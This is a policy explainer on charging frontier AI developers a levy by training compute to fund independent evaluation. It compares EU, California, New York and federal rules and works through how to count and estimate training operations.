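# Charging frontier AI developers by training compute to pay for independent evaluation

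## What a levy on training compute is, and the laws that already count operations

A levy on training compute is a compulsory charge on companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The proceeds would pay for independent evaluation, in which a body other than the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. An evaluator might check whether a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, or whether it works around the limits its operators set.

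Money for such tests is short. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a field of mostly small assessors who risk depending on the companies whose models they test. Philanthropic grants have filled part of the gap, but the paper describes them as unpredictable and insufficient.

Laws in the European Union, California and New York already use the number of training operations to decide which models they cover, but none uses it to calculate a payment.

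### Training, operations and the size of 10^26

A frontier AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets those numbers. The computer starts with random values, takes in a passage of text and predicts the next word. It calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have brought the prediction closer to the real word, and moves each weight a little in that direction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then usually train the model further on selected examples or on tasks that are scored automatically.

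Training a model is done by multiplying and adding numbers that have a decimal point. One such step, say 0.37 times 1.52, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The name refers to the way computers store these numbers, with a point that can sit in different places. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, under whatever counting rule is in force. FLOP per second is a measure of a machine's speed, but much writing on AI abbreviates both the count and the speed as "FLOPs" or "FLOPS", so readers may need to check which is meant.

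The laws use totals of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the last being a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people alive each did one sum a second without stopping, they would need about 400,000 years to get through 10^23 operations, 40 million years for 10^25 and 400 million years for 10^26. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the European threshold and half the American one.

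### Liability, base and rate

A levy is a charge that firms in an industry must pay to fund a stated purpose. Its drafters must decide which firms are liable, what quantity the charge is based on (the base), and how much a firm owes per unit (the rate).

In another industry, New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, already recovers its costs from the firms it regulates. It does so under section 206 of the Financial Services Law, which Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* reproduces. The insurers that pay are those domiciled in the state, including the licensed United States branches of foreign insurers. There is no fixed rate. The department divides what it spends on regulating insurers among them in proportion to the gross premiums each wrote or received on New York risks in the previous calendar year, less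 premiums returned. A company with 4 per cent of the premiums pays 4 per cent of the cost.

A threshold in an AI law determines which developers the law covers, but not how much they owe. Under a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt. Developers whose largest models took 1.1 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 would be covered on identical terms, although the larger of those two models took eighteen times as much computation. To calculate a levy, the legislature would also have to set a base and a rate. At one dollar for every 10^20 operations, the two covered developers would owe $1.1 million and $20 million. The legislature could instead keep the threshold and charge both a flat fee or a share of revenue.

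A levy also requires a more precise count than a threshold does. A developer whose model took somewhere between 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 operations is over the threshold either way, so the uncertainty has no legal effect. If the same developer pays by the operation, its highest possible bill is twice its lowest. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Legal duties can therefore apply before training is finished, but a charge by the operation requires a finished count, or at least an estimate that the authorities later correct.

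### The thresholds and where they stand in December 2026

The lowest compute threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. Under their indicative criterion, a model is "general-purpose", and so within the relevant chapter of the EU AI Act, if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a model that meets the criterion can still fall outside the definition if it is plainly narrow. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

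Article 51(2) of the Act itself has a stronger effect. A general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high-impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating point operations. The Act classes models with such capabilities as having systemic risk, and their providers must evaluate them, track and report serious incidents, and keep them secure. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can amend the threshold. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

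The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required reports on models above that threshold. California then wrote the figure into statute in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the two states' thresholds are identical. The New York text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". A foundation model has broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks.

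The American wording therefore includes whole-number arithmetic, which the European wording leaves out. Both states also add the compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications to the original run's total, which would greatly affect a levy.

Both states also distinguish developers by revenue. A frontier developer is a firm that has trained a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework. The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 instead singled out developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption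 Debate* (2025). On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the spending test with the revenue test.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 10 November 2026 New York opened the portal through which large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register before the Act takes effect, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A week later the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, starts at the same time as the RAISE Act and adds independent audits of compliance, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported.

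New York lawmakers have proposed a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would add spending to operations as a basis for covering developers. It would cover those that spend more than $1 billion on models within three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November that the bill would also require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

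The 10^26 figure also appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, lists matching provisions under the number H.R. 9925. The bill defines a frontier model in nearly the same words as the state laws and has separate revenue and spending tests for large and very large developers. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise but not lower it, taking account of gains in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. If a levy used this threshold to define who pays, every increase would release some firms and leave the rest to cover the same budget.

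### What these laws charge, and to whom

None of these statutes or bills sets a price per operation. The EU Act has no levy on model providers, though it can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 also has no levy and relies on publication, reporting and penalties.

The RAISE Act, by contrast, requires developers to pay for their regulator. The Act creates an office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. Section 1428 requires the department to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the operating expenses of administering the Act, "including all direct and indirect costs". A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the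 required share". If it pays late or not at all, the office may, after a hearing, charge it an additional sum equal to the assessment owed.

By the definition above, this is already a levy on frontier developers. The Act makes clear which firms are liable and what the levy is for, but it doesn't specify the base. It sets shares "pro rata", meaning in proportion, without stating what they are in proportion to. The phrase about direct and indirect costs also appears in section 206, where insurers' shares depend on their premiums. For banks and virtual-currency firms, section 206 lets the superintendent, who heads the department, set whatever proportions he or she thinks "just and reasonable". Neither arrangement mentions frontier developers, so the department will have to fix their base by regulation or in practice. The RAISE Act gives the office a general power to make rules.

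That choice matters a lot even with a small budget. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and two developers must share the bill. Developer A has revenue of $40 billion and used 2 × 10^27 operations in training. Developer B has revenue of $10 billion and used 6 × 10^27.

| Base for the shares | Developer A pays | Developer B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
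| Annual revenue | $9.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Training operations | $3.0 million | $9.0 million |

Developer B's bill nearly quadruples between the revenue base and the compute base, under the same statute and for the same regulator.

The Act does little to help the office charge by training compute. The disclosure statement must identify the developer, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. The Act doesn't require the statement to include training compute or revenue, but the office may require further information and could choose to ask for either.

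The assessment also covers only the cost of administering the Act, which means running the portal, reading incident reports and risk summaries, and keeping the register. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, was appointed only this autumn. A separate body, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, will evaluate the safety and operation of advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers and Infobae both reported that Hochul announced $55 million for the center in donations and capital. A levy for evaluation would have to put a compulsory charge like the assessment toward this kind of testing.

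The federal bill would charge less still. The Under Secretary would collect fees from large frontier developers to offset only the cost of the registration scheme, and the bill again has no base for dividing the fees among developers. Evaluation would be privately contracted. Each large developer would hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own safety framework, and each very large one would also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors, but to guard against capture, the bill would bar them from making an auditor's pay depend on the result and bar either party from holding a financial interest in the other.

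### Proposals for charges and pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie object to that arrangement. They cite Enron, the American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored its fraud. They propose an AI Assessment Fund, which would collect money from the leading AI companies, then choose and pay the assessors itself. Assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period. They suggest charging each company 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. Top companies spend between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies.

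The proposal specifies the payers, base and rate, but contributions are voluntary. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would gather the founding members and provide the first tranche of money. The fund would become a levy only if a government made contributions compulsory. Capital expenditure is related to training compute, since much of it buys the chips used for training. But those chips also serve customers, and a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital expenditure to declare.

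*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, asks Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute into a permanent, independent regulator, which could be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration partly is. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. The number matches the EU Act's, but it is ControlAI's own choice and triggers a licence rather than a presumption. Data centres and cloud providers would need a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, a speed at which a centre would take a little over three years to complete 10^25 operations. The proposal sets thresholds for both total operations and speed but, like New York's statute, no base for the fees.

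The closest proposal to a charge per training operation is Sammet and Wale's "data tax" on training large models, which came out of an AI governance hackathon. The tax is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes of training data, above an exempt minimum. Sammet and Wale rejected a plain charge per byte because it would fall on harmless work with large datasets, such as medical imaging or a count of the most common words on the internet. Multiplying by model size shifts the tax toward large general models. For language models, the product of size and data also roughly determines the number of training operations, so the tax would work much like a levy on compute without anyone having to count operations.

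They also defend making the tax proportional to the data. A developer would then gain nothing by splitting a dataset and training on the pieces in turn, because the separate bills would add up to the same total. A steeply rising schedule would also be fragile. Suppose the authorities set one to make models of a certain size unaffordable, and a technical advance then delivers the same capability with half the parameters. The bill could fall to almost nothing, whereas under a linear tax it would fall only by half.

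Sammet and Wale, though, aim to slow AI development down. They call their charge a Pigouvian tax, which discourages an activity by making it more expensive. Their worked example sets the bill for ChatGPT at $1 billion, about 200 times what the training run cost. The rate of a levy for evaluation would instead be set by the budget for testing. Sammet and Wale would spend the proceeds on social programmes or safety research, and do not discuss using them for evaluation.

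None of these proposals would fund independent evaluation by charging per operation. The data tax comes nearest, and its worked example shows how much the bill depends on how the base is defined. Sammet and Wale use the size of GPT-3 and take the model's training data to be 45 terabytes of text. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives 45 terabytes as the size of the web crawl before filtering and 570 gigabytes as the size after. At the same rate, a charge on the filtered text would be about $13 million instead of $1 billion.

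## Deciding which computation to charge for

A charge per operation has the same weakness as Sammet and Wale's data tax, because the bill depends on what is counted. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, the pre-training stage used 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, so a rule that counted only pre-training would have come close to the right total. Developers now also use a lot of compute to write training text, train helper models and score a model's answers, and the published counting rules differ on how much of this to include.

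### One model under five rules

Take a hypothetical developer that spent 2.77 × 10^26 operations on its latest model and the work behind it:

- Pre-training, the stage of next-word prediction, took 8.5 × 10^25 operations.
- A larger "teacher" model took 1 × 10^26 operations to train. The new model then learned from the teacher's output, a method called distillation.
- The teacher wrote private training text for the new model, known as synthetic data, at a cost of 1 × 10^25.
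- Reinforcement learning, or training on automatically scored attempts at tasks, took 2 × 10^25.
- Experiments that the developer later abandoned took 6 × 10^25.
- Testing took 2 × 10^24.

The EU's rule is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). When comparing a model with the 10^25 threshold, a provider should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The annex gives examples of what to include and leave out.

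*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposed a narrower test. It counts a computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers would not need to track in detail any techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total.

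The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, excludes discarded versions of a model but does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or testing. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has an even shorter definition, which covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification".

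The broadest rule would count all the computation that led to the finished model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, defines training compute in roughly this way, including data preparation and, recursively, the computation behind any teacher model. The recursion stops where a person has significantly changed the input. This exception might exclude the abandoned experiments, since only the researchers' conclusions from them reached the final model, and the total would then be about 2.2 × 10^26. The last column below ignores this exception.

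| Stage | Operations (× 10^25) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | U.S. House of Representatives bill | Everything upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.5 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 1 | Counts | Out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
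| Training the teacher | 10 | Out | Out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Abandoned experiments | 6 | Out | Out | Out | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Testing | 0.2 | Out | Out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Total, leaving out what a rule does not mention | | 11.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 27.7 |

At one dollar per 10^20 operations, the developer would owe $1.05 million under the narrowest rules and $2.77 million under the widest. The totals for the Forum and the House bill are also less certain than they look. The Forum doesn't say whether to count the synthetic data, the teacher model and the testing, and a regulator who counted them would reach 2.17 × 10^26 operations.

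### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

All five rules include the training that follows pre-training, which used to take too little computation to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, fine-tuning on selected examples took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the computation for its R1 reasoning model on this later training.

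In reinforcement learning, producing the attempts a model learns from can take most of the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it. A rule that covered only the updates to the weights would leave out more than 99 per cent of the total. Their test includes the search because the moves were valuable only to the program as it was at that moment.

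Their 20 per cent allowance is harder to apply to a levy. Reinforcement learning makes up 19 per cent of the hypothetical model's 1.05 × 10^26, so the developer could certify that it falls within the allowance and stop tracking it, unless the authority asked for it. If the developer then left it out, the total would fall to 8.5 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and the developer would owe nothing.

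Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count the same work in full. They recommend counting fine-tuning, in which they include reinforcement learning, once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning produces a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 per cent once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. The hypothetical developer's reinforcement learning comes to 24 per cent of its pre-training compute alone, which is above the threshold.

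Either percentage would make a levy jump suddenly. A developer that spent 14 per cent on fine-tuning would pay nothing for it, while one that spent 16 per cent would pay for all of it. Erben and colleagues justify their allowance by the error in the estimates, and point out that thresholds work in multiples of ten. A levy isn't charged in such large steps, and the untracked work here is worth $200,000.

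Some allowance still makes sense, because some steps are tiny. Erben and colleagues calculate that one late stage in training Tülu 405B, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations. At the illustrative rate, the charge would be $5. A fixed allowance of, say, 10^23 operations a year for all minor steps would spare developers the bookkeeping and reduce the levy's revenue by at most $1,000 per firm each year.

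### Synthetic data

The totals under the European Commission's rule and in the JRC study differ only because of private synthetic data. Generating synthetic text is physically the same work as producing attempts in reinforcement learning, since in both cases a chip runs a model and stores its output. Erben and colleagues treat the two differently because a developer can keep synthetic text and use it to train other models, so they consider generating it closer to making a dataset than to training.

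They add two practical reasons. Nobody counts the effort behind human-written text, and a rule should not favour a company that buys synthetic data over one that makes its own. The computation is also hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, draws on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose owners have not disclosed their compute.

The European Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away, because Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the 10.

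*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, had asked the Commission to drop this requirement. It argued that developers rarely train on a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the computation used to generate the part they keep. Counting every sample meets much of this objection, because the developer only has to log the computation as it generates the data, without tracking which samples it later uses.

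Two of the Commission's exemptions could let developers reduce a levy. The first covers synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore avoid the charge by publishing its dataset, although giving the data to competitors would usually cost more than the $100,000 at stake here. The second covers experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded". A developer that keeps 10 samples out of 100 counts the compute for all 100, but one that keeps none may count no compute, so the bill could depend on how the developer divides the work into batches.

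Even so, including private synthetic data seems the better choice for a levy. The developer controls the chips, so it can log the computation used to make the data. If the levy left this data out, a developer could also generate its reinforcement learning attempts in advance and call them a dataset. The levy would have to exclude bought data, unless the seller belongs to the same corporate group, because the buyer can't know how much computation went into making it.

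### Teacher models

The teacher is the largest item in the example. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a teacher when it supplies signals specific to the model in training, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The European Commission also excludes the training of "parent" models used in distillation.

Pistillo and Villalobos see a loophole in the use of a teacher model, which lets a developer stay below the threshold while producing a model as capable as one that would have crossed it. They recommend that regulators assume such methods reduce the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. That assumption is reasonable for deciding whether a model deserves scrutiny, but if it were used to calculate the charge, a developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 operations would be billed for 1.05 × 10^27, most of which nobody carried out.

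Counting the teacher's actual training compute toward the student's bill avoids that but creates two other problems. If the teacher's developer has already paid the levy on it and then uses it to train five smaller models, this rule would charge for the same 10^26 operations five more times. And if the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer won't know the figure. It is simpler to charge the company that trained the teacher once for that training. That works only if the teacher's training is chargeable, which depends on how the law treats runs below the threshold.

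### Abandoned experiments and testing

The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all leave abandoned experiments out of the count, for similar reasons. The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. The Forum argues that information from discarded branches does not explicitly enter the final model. Erben and colleagues compare such experiments to earlier published research, which every new model also draws on but nobody counts.

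However, those lessons helped make the model good, and in the example they took more than half as much computation as the final training run. A developer could also avoid the charge by calling a run an experiment, stopping it, and starting the next run from its weights. The Commission prevents this by requiring providers to include the computation behind any existing weights that they build into a model. A levy could use the same test and exempt a run only if no later model uses its weights or data.

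Testing is the smallest item, worth $20,000, but there is a particular reason to exclude it from a levy that pays for testing. If testing counted, a developer that doubled its safety tests would raise its own bill. Runs that an independent evaluator carried out on the developer's machines might count too, in which case the evaluation funded by the levy would increase the amount the developer owed.

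The exemption needs a boundary because the same automatically scored tasks can be used to test a model or to train it by reinforcement learning. The Commission exempts only "purely diagnostic" work. If a developer trains on the transcripts of its tests, it should count the computation that produced them. A legislature might also want to exempt training intended to make a model safer. Erben and colleagues advise against this because safety techniques are often hard to tell from ones that add capability, and the same technique can do both.

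### Operations of different precision

Computers can store a number in 32 bits (binary digits), 16, 8 or fewer. Halving the length typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform each second. An 8-bit multiplication is less work than a 32-bit one, but the European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count them equally. Erben and colleagues explain that models trained with the same number of operations in different formats have nearly the same abilities.

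Suppose two developers each carry out 10^26 operations, one in 16-bit numbers and the other in 8-bit, and each owes $1 million. The developer using 8-bit numbers needs its chips for about half as long, so its levy is roughly twice as large relative to what it spent on them. Counting all operations equally suits a levy meant to track a model's capability better than one meant to track cost.

Erben and colleagues depart from equal treatment in one case. BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit weights, replaces multiplications with binary operations and additions, which cuts energy use by a factor of 8.8 to 38.8. They suggest that such a model's operation count could be about 38 times smaller, but they derive that factor from the energy the operations use, not from the number of operations. On that basis, the hypothetical model's pre-training count would fall from 8.5 × 10^25 to about 2.2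 × 10^24 operations, and its charge from $850,000 to $22,000. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the charge is per operation or based on some measure of the work each operation involves. An EU levy would also need to explicitly cover whole-number arithmetic.

The Commission and the Forum also leave out recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which adds operations without making the model more capable. A developer that estimates its total from chip activity will have to subtract these operations.

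### Why a levy needs a closed list

The European Commission decided against an exhaustive list because the techniques are too varied and change too quickly. This is sensible for a threshold, since every total in the table above is over both 10^25 and 10^26, and the developer's duties would be the same. Under a levy, however, each doubtful operation that is counted adds to what the developer pays.

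Missing a new technique also has different consequences for a threshold rule and a levy. A dangerous model may go unexamined under a threshold rule, so a broad general rule is safer, whereas with a levy the fund loses some money or the other payers make it up. Suppose another developer also used 1.05 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and reinforcement learning, but had no teacher, synthetic data or experiments and did negligible testing. If the two share a fixed budget, each pays half under Erben and colleagues' rule. If everything upstream counts, the developer with the teacher pays about 73 per cent.

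A levy would therefore work better with a closed list, so that developers are charged only for the types of computation it names. On the arguments above, the list would include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (including the model's attempts), and the generation of private synthetic data (including discarded samples). It would exclude recomputation, tests whose output never enters training, and runs from which nothing is kept. The hypothetical model would be charged for 1.15 × 10^26 operations, the same count as under the Commission's guidelines, and the teacher model would be charged separately.

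Closed lists go out of date. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers an incentive to design systems that comply technically while avoiding its purpose, and that computing methods can change within a year. They also worry that a definition could change between the start of a model's training and its release. Revising the list every year would deal with new techniques, and applying the version in force when a run began would protect developers that had already made their plans.

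At the illustrative rate, developers would have little incentive to redesign a model around the levy. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 operations at roughly $7 million, and the levy on them would be $100,000, or about 1.4 per cent. The EU and American rules leave out computation used to answer users' questions. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it for thresholds, because a developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times more computation on answering can usually make do with about a hundredth of the training. But few developers would rebuild their service to save 1.4 per cent of training costs. Classifying an expensive run as an experiment after the fact costs nothing, so the wording of the list matters more for experiments.

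### Merged models, shared bases and updates

The rules described so far add up the computation behind one model, but developers usually train one large base, adapt it into several products, and keep updating them. Suppose a developer trains a base with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then makes a chat version and a coding version, using another 10^25 operations for each, and a year later updates the chat version with 3 × 10^25 more. It has carried out 1.7 × 10^26 operations in all.

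| Method | Charged for the two versions | Charged for the update | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's cumulative total | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | $4.2 million |
| Best version in each six-month period | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | $2.9 million |
| Each operation once | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.3 × 10^26 | $1.7 million |

Charging each model on its cumulative total would bill the developer three times for training the base model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, to avoid the expense of assessing every version. That is practical for reporting, but a charge on the same basis would miss the coding version's own training and still bill for the base model again with the update.

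Charging each operation only once would require the developer to keep a ledger of each run, the weights it started from and whether the developer has already paid for the operations used to train them. An update would add only its new operations. A model's cumulative total would still decide whether it is over the threshold. If a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was exempt and an update of 2 × 10^25 took the total over a threshold of 10^26, the developer would then owe for all 1.1 × 10^26 operations, because it had paid for none of them before.

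It is less clear who owes the charge for a base model's training when another company adapts the model. Suppose the developer publishes the weights and a small firm fine-tunes them with 5 × 10^24 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives bill adds the original training run to later fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and does not require the same company to have done both. Read literally, the bill would treat the small firm's model as a frontier model trained with 1.25 × 10^26 operations. A levy on that total would charge the firm $1.25 million, whereas a levy on the fine-tuning alone would charge it $50,000.

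*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* raised a similar objection to the Commission's draft, which added the computation used to modify a model to the computation used to train the original. Companies that modify a model may not know how much computation went into the original, and a trivial change could push a model just under 10^25 operations over the threshold. Developers might then skip minor safety fixes to stay below it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a separate test for fine-tuning in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A fine-tuned copy would have become a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

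The fairest rule for a levy is to charge each company for the operations it carried out or paid someone else to carry out. The small firm would owe at most $50,000, and a minimum like SB 1047's would exempt it. Companies in the same group would have to count as one, or a developer could train its base model in one subsidiary and fine-tune it in another.

Merging raises the reverse problem, because several smaller runs end up in one model. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, combined into a "mixture of experts", a design in which only parts of the model process each input. The European Commission's guidelines would count the training of all ten, or 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, or 10^25, because they think combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could hide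 computation this way. For models that specialised separately from the same base, they would count the base once and add each model's specialised training, as a ledger would.

With a ledger, the legislature need not choose between adding runs together and taking the largest when the runs have already been charged. The ledger does not help with runs that were too small to be charged, such as the teacher's in the hypothetical example. The teacher was trained with exactly 10^26 operations, which is not "greater than" the American threshold, so a levy limited to models above the threshold would not cover it. The legislature could instead use the threshold only to decide which companies pay, and charge those companies for all the listed training they do, including teachers and the parts of merged models. The hypothetical developer would owe $1.15 million for its new model and $1 million for the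 teacher. It would owe nothing more for the teacher's training when it distils its next model from the teacher.

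## Estimating a model's training compute

Once a levy lists the chargeable computation, the developer has to estimate the number of operations in each item. Developers calculate this from quantities they already record rather than counting operations one by one. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods. The hardware-based method uses the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. The architecture-based method uses the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. Both take only a few multiplications, but one can give a result twice as large as the other for the same model.

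### The hardware-based method

The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where:

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).
- L is the time the chips ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, which the manufacturer publishes.
- U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that training achieved on average.

NVIDIA gives the peak speed of its H100 as 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format. An H100 running for one hour at 40 per cent utilisation performs 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 × 0.4 operations, or about 1.4 × 10^18. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million such hours.

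Developers often change the number of chips during a run, in which case they apply the formula to each period and add the results. Suppose a developer uses 8,192 H100s for 30 days at 43 per cent utilisation, then 16,384 for 60 days at 41 per cent. The first period comes to 9.0 × 10^24 operations and the second to 3.44 × 10^25, for a total of 4.3 × 10^25. If the developer assumed that the larger cluster ran for all 90 days, its estimate would be 5.2 × 10^25, which is 19 per cent too high. If a cluster mixes types of chip, the Commission's formula uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

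Many developers publish the product of N and L as GPU-hours, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives H. Utilisation is the hardest to estimate because it varies from run to run and few developers publish it.

### The architecture-based method

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the computer multiplies a value by each of the model's weights and adds the result to a running sum, so each weight takes two operations per token. In the backward pass, the computer starts from the error in that prediction and works back through the model. At each weight, it calculates how the weight should change and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer, which takes about four more operations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and Erben and colleagues both derive the total of six this way. The training compute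 for a model with P parameters that trains on D tokens is therefore C = 6 × P × D. If a developer freezes some weights during fine-tuning, those weights take four operations instead of six, because the computer doesn't need to calculate how to change them.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 × 10^9 and 15.6 × 10^12 gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the paper's figure.

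The number of tokens in a dataset depends on how the developer splits the text. Meta's new tokenizer fits an average of 3.94 characters of English into a token, up from 3.17 for its previous models. The same text therefore produces about 20 per cent fewer tokens and takes about 20 per cent fewer operations to train on. A developer can look up its own token count, but an outsider who knows only the size of the dataset has to estimate it.

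The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which Llama and most other language models compare each token with other tokens in the same passage. Longer passages need more comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a term for this step, equal to 12 × layers × width × passage length for each token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The term adds 8 per cent to the six operations per parameter on passages of 8,192 tokens, and 134 per cent on passages of 131,072 tokens, where attention takes more work than everything else.

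Meta used the long passages for only about 5 per cent of the tokens. Erben and colleagues find that the simple formula's result for this model differs by about 6 per cent from that of a detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations. For a newer model, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the omitted attention at about 2 per cent of all operations. The error is larger for small models because they are narrower. By the same formula, passages of 8,192 tokens add 15 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 27 per cent for the 8-billion one.

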